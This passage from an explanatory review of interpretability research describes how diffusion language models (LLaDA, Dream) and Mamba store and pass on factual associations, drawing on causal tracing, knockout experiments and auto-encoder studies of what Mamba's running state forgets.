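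At first, a second group of MLPs around layers 18 to 25 also looked important for recall. When Guo and colleagues restored the early layers but kept the later group in its corrupted states, the recovered share fell from 95 to 2 percent. When they restored the later group and kept the early layers in their corrupted states, recovery was complete. The later layers therefore seem to carry forward what the early layers retrieved.

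The subject's state in LLaDA may hold different information than in a one-way model, because the subject can attend to the words after it, starting in the first layer. When Guo and colleagues restored that layer's attention outputs but let the subject attend only to the relation words, they kept 84 percent of the effect, compared with 21 percent when the subject could attend only to its own tokens.

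In a separate test, they used the subject's states to search four written statements about the same entity for the one with the right fact. After they removed what the first layer's attention had added from the relation words, the states still identified the entity every time, but the search found the right fact no more often than chance. LLaDA and Dream may therefore look up the specific fact needed to complete the prompt, instead of first adding many facts and selecting one later. One-way models could do something similar when the relation comes before the name.

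Guo and colleagues describe Dream as "independently trained" and treat it as an independent confirmation. It is independent of LLaDA but not of one-way models, because it derives from Qwen2.5.

### Mamba's running state

Mamba also processes text from left to right, but it has neither attention nor separate MLPs. In each layer, a running state of fixed size passes from one token to the next:

new state = A × old state + B × current input

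output = C × state

A determines how much of the old state remains, B determines what the current token adds, and C determines what the layer reads. These values can depend on the current token, so the model can keep more from some tokens than from others.

Mamba still computes a hidden state for each position at each layer, and an experimenter can save and restore these states. But the model does not keep them for later use, so at "downtown" it has only what remains in its running states and in a small store of the most recent inputs.

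In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8B. They replaced each subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored hidden states one at a time. Restoring states in the early and middle layers at the last subject token again had a strong effect. The effect at this token lasted up to layer 46, then almost disappeared and moved to the prediction position. This shift was sharper than in Pythia-2.8B, an attention-based model of similar size.

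The researchers then stopped selected tokens from passing information forward, ten layers at a time, in prompts about 700 facts. Blocking all the subject's tokens did the most damage in the earliest layers and again around layers 43 to 48. The early damage fits the stage in which the model combines the tokens of the name, and the later damage fits the transfer of information to the prediction position. Blocking only the last subject token did the most damage around layers 20 and 21, perhaps because the model needs the complete name by then to retrieve facts about the subject.

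Sharma and colleagues suggest that reading order produces this pattern in both kinds of model. In their account, the end of a name is a "singular moment" when the model can first recognise the subject and recognising it is useful. Mamba shows the pattern despite having no attention, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't require attention. LLaDA has no fixed reading order, so it poses the same problem for this proposal as for the usual explanation.

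#### How the subject reaches the answer

The running state is a sum, so researchers can separate out what one earlier token contributes to a later one. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, used this to build an equivalent of attention knockout. The contribution of token j to the output at token i has the form

contribution = C(i) × (product of A over the steps from j to i) × B(j) × input(j)

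and setting it to zero removes that one connection. They tested three kinds of Mamba model and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models knew. In every model, cutting the connection from the subject to the prediction position in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. Llama 3 and Mistral models gave similar results.

In the formula, a feature fades slowly if its A is close to 1 and disappears after a few tokens if its A is close to 0. When Endy and colleagues removed only the slowest-fading third of features from the connection, the effect was almost the same as removing all of them. Removing the fastest-fading third had very little effect. The information about the subject evidently travels in features that fade slowly enough to last from the name to the answer.

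In two of the Mamba models, blocking the prediction position's connection to itself in the last layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however likely the answer had been before. The researchers have no explanation for this result, which calls for some caution about the method. The intervention may push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

### What forgetting means in Mamba

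In a GPT or Llama model, a fragment can become unreadable at the end of a name and still be available at its own position. Mamba carries earlier text forward only in its running states, so once they have lost "Space", the model can't recover the word from the text unless it appears again. Otherwise, the model can only reconstruct the word from other information, such as the tower's identity and what it learned in training about the tower's name.

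To find out what gets lost, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, ran texts of 4 to 256 tokens through Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They gave the final running states to a second Mamba model, which they had trained to write out the original text. For each token they calculated

omission rate = 1 − (occurrences in the reconstruction / occurrences in the original)

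With the smallest model, reconstructions of 4-token texts scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original. The score fell to 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Causal tracing uses short factual prompts, so its results are little evidence of whether a model retains a name in a long document.

Some kinds of token were much more likely to disappear. The researchers measured this on 256-token stretches of news text.

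| Kind of token | Omission rate, 130 million parameters | Omission rate, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organisations | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Organisations had the highest omission rate of any kind of name in both models, and places had the lowest in the larger model. The models may handle numbers badly partly because each number is rare. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, whereas each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Hossain and colleagues did not show that rarity also explains the high omission rate for organisations.

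An omission does not prove that the running state had lost the token, because the second model may have failed to read it. A correct reconstruction also does not prove that the state held the whole name, since the second model can guess a familiar place name from partial information. The omission rate does not measure word order either, so "Needle Space" would count as a perfect reconstruction of "Space Needle".

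The paper also leaves unclear which part of a text is most affected. Its main text reports that tokens at the beginning disappear up to six times as often as those at the end, but a figure caption describes more errors at later positions. The main text's account fits better with a running state in which older information fades.

These measurements cover only the tokens of a name. A running state could lose the exact words "Space Needle" and still indicate that the text was about a tower in Seattle, but this would count as a failed reconstruction. To test this, a researcher could mention a landmark early in a long text, check whether the second model can write its name, and then ask the original Mamba model which city the landmark is in. Correct answers about landmarks whose names the second model could not write would suggest that Mamba can keep a subject's identity after losing the tokens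 of its name.
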